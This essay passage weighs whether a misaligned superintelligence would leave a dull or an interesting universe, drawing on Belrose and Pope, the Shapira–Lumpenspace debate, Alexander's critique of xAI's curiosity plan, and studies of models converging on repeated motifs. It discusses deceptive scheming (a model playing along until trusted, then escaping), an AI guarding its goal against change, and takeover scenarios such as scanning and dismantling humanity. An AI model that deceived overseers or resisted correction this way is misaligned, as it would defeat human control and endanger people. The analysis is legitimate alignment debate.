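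Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise a related argument from Carlsmith. He pointed out that an AI with almost any long-term goal might scheme, whereas an AI that earns high rewards honestly needs a fairly specific goal, so he thought we should expect a schemer, other things being equal. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic.

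Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. About 10^430,096,561 ways of answering all the problems agree with those 992 examples, and practically all of them give wrong answers to most of the rest. Judging by this count alone, we would expect the network to fail on new problems, but networks trained in this way can solve them. Other researchers have deliberately produced networks that get nearly every training example right and do no better than chance on new ones. So bad solutions exist, often close to good ones, but ordinary training avoids them.

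This is a convincing reply to anyone who only counts goals. It is less effective against the 2022 post, which gave simple goals more weight. Addition is probably one of the simplest rules that fit the 992 problems, so a search weighted towards simple rules would find it too.

Belrose and Pope point out that "simple" has no single meaning, and that in one reasonable sense calling a goal simple only repeats the claim that it is likely. They also expect scheming to be difficult for neural networks. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually with the input, while a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices subtle signs that it is no longer being tested and could escape. This is weak evidence against deceptive goals, since today's language models can already give opposite answers when someone adds "not" to a question.

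### Errors made while aiming

Another commenter on the 2022 post thought it was misleading to talk about accidents at all. If engineers aim a rover at Mars and make one small mistake, it will probably miss by a little. Likewise, if people try to give an AI good values and make a small mistake, a near miss is quite likely. A near miss would be improbable only if they made many large mistakes.

The objection was again deception. A model that is only playing along will appear to be heading for Mars until people start relying on it, and then it may go anywhere. The first commenter compared this to a rocket crashing on the launchpad, but expected developers to have some technique for preventing it. Training might also give the AI roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to deceive anyone.

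Another participant observed that evolution, without foresight, still produced many people who want children for their own sake, which is fairly close to what it selected for. Engineers can plan ahead, so they might do much better.

The comparison with Mars is good, but it also shows how much a small miss can matter. NASA planned for the Mars Climate Orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above the planet in 1999, but it passed at about 57 kilometres because one team had used imperial units and another metric. The error was tiny relative to a journey of over 600 million kilometres, yet the orbiter was lost. An AI that narrowly misses human values could also leave nothing interesting, depending on which value it misses. It might still leave a fascinating galaxy if it lacked only the human sense of humour, but if it lacked only boredom, it might repeat a single experience over and over.

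Developers now train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models already have detailed concepts of friendship, discovery and boredom. Yudkowsky didn't consider this advantage in his 2009 essay. A goal that would take 10,000 bits to describe from scratch might take far fewer with a model that has such concepts. Near misses would then lose most of their disadvantage in the calculation above.

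However, a model can learn what people like without having it as a goal, and a powerful search for the *best* example of a concept may find something very odd. Belrose and Pope describe a hospital system in which a language model suggests many plans for an operation and a second model picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, if the system considered enough plans, it would choose something like having the staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. Their point is that the system wouldn't plot against the hospital, and they may well be right. But a future run in the same way would be very dull.

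Writing has the same problem. A language model has learned what essays are like, so if we ask it for a typical one, we get something readable. But if we search for the text it gives the highest probability per word, we are likely to get one word repeated over and over. An AI with human concepts could therefore leave an interesting future if it produced typical examples of what people like, but a monotonous one if it maximised a score.

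### Would a clever mind reject a dull goal?

Yudkowsky also considered the idea that any superintelligence with a silly goal would notice that its utility function was wrong and rewrite it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has made a similar argument about Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that wants to calculate the decimals of pi. Goertzel thought this was an unlikely goal for a superintelligence because the calculation doesn't need a great mind. If someone built one with that goal and connected it to the real world, he expected it to end up with a "less idiotic" goal.

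A critic on LessWrong replied that pi was a terrible example, because people happily devote their lives to it. They look for patterns in the digits, invent faster ways to calculate them, build computers for the job, and celebrate Pi Day. This shows that a clever mind can be obsessed with pi. But most of these activities aren't calculating digits, and an optimiser would do them only if they led to more digits. It could be much less interesting to talk to than a mathematician, even if it were cleverer than any of them.

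Liron Shapira's *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)* (2026) contains a more sweeping version of the claim. Lumpenspace, a writer who wants more intelligence in the world, saw around a 30% chance that no biological humans would remain, but a near-zero chance that nothing of value would remain. He didn't expect AIs to share our morality and accepted that their world might look horrible to us, and he was certain only that their goals wouldn't be boring.

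Shapira asked Lumpenspace to imagine a program that can plan towards any goal and has spent 20 years pursuing paperclips. Shapira wanted to know why it would stop and say it was bored if nobody had programmed boredom into it. Lumpenspace answered that a program with such powerful means and such primitive ends could never exist. He argued that goals become more varied and easier to change from a thermostat to a mouse to a person, and that somewhere around crows or primates, animals start to examine their own goals. He also couldn't imagine the mathematician John von Neumann wanting above all to be the world's best sudoku player.

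Shapira replied with the example of Jiro Ono, a Japanese chef who has spent his life trying to make perfect sushi. Shapira accepted that people with a rare talent for stimulating and useful work are more likely to pursue it, but thought this was a weak reason to trust that no AI would ever be content with something trivial.

The evidence from animals is weak, partly because all animals come from the same evolutionary process. Another writer on LessWrong compared species and concluded that spiders, sea urchins and most fish tolerate extremely monotonous lives, while parrots, dogs and people suffer from them. The species that suffer tend to have large brains, long lives and few offspring. But the writer counted animals as tolerant of boredom largely because they didn't move much. Even if the pattern is real, it may exist because long-lived animals have to keep learning as their surroundings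 change, rather than because intelligence itself causes boredom.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that an intelligent mind needn't share our standard for which goals are boring either. A paperclip maximiser could know why people find paperclips boring and still have no reason to make fewer. To the maximiser, a boring activity would be one that led to no more paperclips. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that the values that would condemn the maximiser's goal are in human brains and won't appear in the machine on their own.

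Lumpenspace also argued that an AI that wanted copies of itself would lose to one that wanted intelligence. This argument doesn't depend on any mind finding paperclips boring. Shapira answered that the first AI could also seek intelligence, as a means of making copies. It would put clever guards on its borders and run a research department to study its rivals, while the interior of its territory filled up with stupid copies. This seems right, and it suggests that competition would make the borders of an AI's territory interesting but have little effect on the interior.

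Lumpenspace replied that an AI can't keep improving itself without changing what it wants, because nature has always turned means into ends. Evolution did this to people, as Yudkowsky also says in his account of boredom. But people had no say in it, whereas an AI that understood its goal would try to prevent any change that would lead to fewer paperclips. The argument works better for the period before an AI can protect its goal. If developers rewarded an AI for exploring during that period, it might come to value exploration for its own sake, though because of its training rather than its intelligence.

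Lumpenspace pointed out that our ancestor Australopithecus would have been terrified by a picture of a modern city. He was glad that Australopithecus never got to impose its values on us, since we now have art. Many people would agree, but people tend to approve of the world they grew up in, as the comparison with the year 1000 showed, and a paperclip maximiser could be equally glad that humans had failed to impose their values on it.

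### A maximally curious AI

If a clever AI won't find an interesting goal by itself, people could try to give it one. In July 2023, Elon Musk said his new company, xAI, planned to make an AI as curious as possible. He expected it to be on humanity's side because people make the universe more interesting, just as Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars". He preferred this to programming an AI with a morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. Musk was still defending the idea in late 2025, when he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that truth, beauty and curiosity were the three most important things for AI.

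Schmidhuber, who developed compression progress as a theory of curiosity, has similarly said that curious AIs will be fascinated by life and will want to protect it, at least as long as they don't fully understand it.

To spare us, an AI that had spread across the galaxy would have to leave alone only about six parts in 10^17 of the galaxy's material, since the Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10^24 kilograms and the galaxy has about 10^41. Even a faint interest in living people might be enough for it to do so. But before the AI had left the solar system, the Earth would be one of its most convenient sources of material. The AI could also use less material to keep what it found interesting, by storing scans of people's brains. If a scan of one brain took 10^16 bits, scans of eight billion people would take 8 × 10^25 bits. An optimiser with 10^50 bits of memory could store them all about 10^24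 times over.

The blogger Scott Alexander predicted something like this in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He expected a maximally curious superintelligence to scan everyone, destroy the originals, run simulations until it understood intelligent life, and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. He liked Musk's affection for curiosity, but pointed out that scientists' interest in fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. Researchers have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat swims before it drowns.

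A curious AI might find our suffering as informative as our happiness, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. After studying us for a thousand years, it might find intelligent lizards more interesting and replace us with them. It might also be curious about the wrong parts of us. Alexander suggested that if fingerprints turned out to be more complex than cooking, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

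These objections show that being interesting gives people very little protection, but they don't show that the future would be dull. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would keep looking for new things to study, and its experiments might go on for as long as there was anything left to discover. Of the goals considered so far, this one might produce the galaxy that an outside scientist would find most interesting, though it might also be one of the worst galaxies for anyone the AI experimented on.

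Alexander also objected that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Developers can reward behaviour that looks curious, but many goals produce the same behaviour during training. A model might explore lost cities in the jungle and send probes to the moons of Neptune because its goal is to be certain of the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that certainty by emptying the solar system. Another model might be curious only about things that already exist. It might forbid people to have children, because children would complicate what it was trying to learn. A third might measure interest by complexity and replace everyone with random noise.

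The last case also arises with the measures that give noise the top score. Compression progress would avoid it, since static offers nothing to learn, but developers would still have to choose which observer's learning counts. Musk wanted to avoid choosing whose morality an AI should have, but a plan based on curiosity requires choosing whose curiosity it should have. Alexander's fingerprint example shows that this choice could matter just as much to us.

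Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could order it to be curious, and if it began dissecting people, he could tell it to stop. If he started with an AI that was only curious, he couldn't stop it. How well an obedient AI behaves depends on who gives the orders, but Alexander argued that Musk would be imposing his own choice either way, and that under the curiosity plan he couldn't reverse it.

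### What present models do when nobody guides them

No existing AI could fill a galaxy, but researchers have let some models run by themselves and watched what they made. In late 2025 Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau published a study in the journal *Patterns* in which two models played a version of the game of telephone. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a sentence, LLaVA described the picture in words, the first model drew a new picture from that description, and so on. In one starting prompt, reported in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025), someone sitting alone in nature finds an old book of exactly eight pages, written in a forgotten language.

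The researchers ran the loop 700 times, for 100 rounds each. They varied the prompts and used seven levels of randomness in the models' choices. According to the paper's abstract, every run ended in one of just 12 motifs, such as a stormy lighthouse or the inside of a palace. The researchers called the results "visual elevator music". Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) adds that the runs converged quickly on generic city scenes, grand buildings and countryside.

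Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that the pattern held across four image generators and four describers, and with longer prompts. In runs extended to as many as 1,000 rounds, the pictures usually settled after about 100, but a few suddenly changed to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later. Hintze thought much of this came from the training data, because the models had learned from the kinds of pictures people take.

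Much of it would happen in any chain of imperfect copies. If an unusual detail, such as the number of pages in the book, has a 90% chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving 100 rounds is

0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 38,000. Something familiar replaces it, and familiar things are easy to describe and draw again. People do this too. In experiments that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published in 1932, a drawing of an owl gradually turned into a cat as one person after another copied it from memory.

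Conversations between language models can also settle into a pattern. Anthropic described an example in the May 2025 system card for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its researchers let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with few or no instructions. Nearly all the conversations soon turned to consciousness. In a sample of 200, the word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to cosmic unity and gratitude, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages.

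Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that the conversations tended to reach from many different starting points. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of safety tests in which the models had a specific task or role. Unlike in the image loop, the two Claudes could see everything they had already said, so forgetting doesn't explain the repetition. A more likely explanation is that developers train such models to be warm and agreeable, and two agreeable speakers encourage each other.

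Even separate models tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 language models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Many of these models learned from similar text through similar training, so a group of different AIs might be less varied than its size suggests.

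These results are a poor guide to the paperclip galaxy, because a universe-filling optimiser would repeat itself for a different reason. It would have compared the alternatives and found that repetition served its goal best. The image loop has no goal and remembers only the latest picture or caption, so it couldn't detect that it was repeating itself. None of these models was learning from its results or gathering resources.

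The experiments are more useful as a check on two hopes about present methods. One is that randomness will keep an AI's output varied, but the pictures in the image loop converged even at higher randomness settings. The other is that a model that has learned many human concepts will produce interesting things if people leave it alone. These models had learned from an enormous range of human pictures and writing, and their output still drifted towards lighthouses and cosmic unity. Systems such as ASAL and OMNI found much more variety, but they were designed to search for it.
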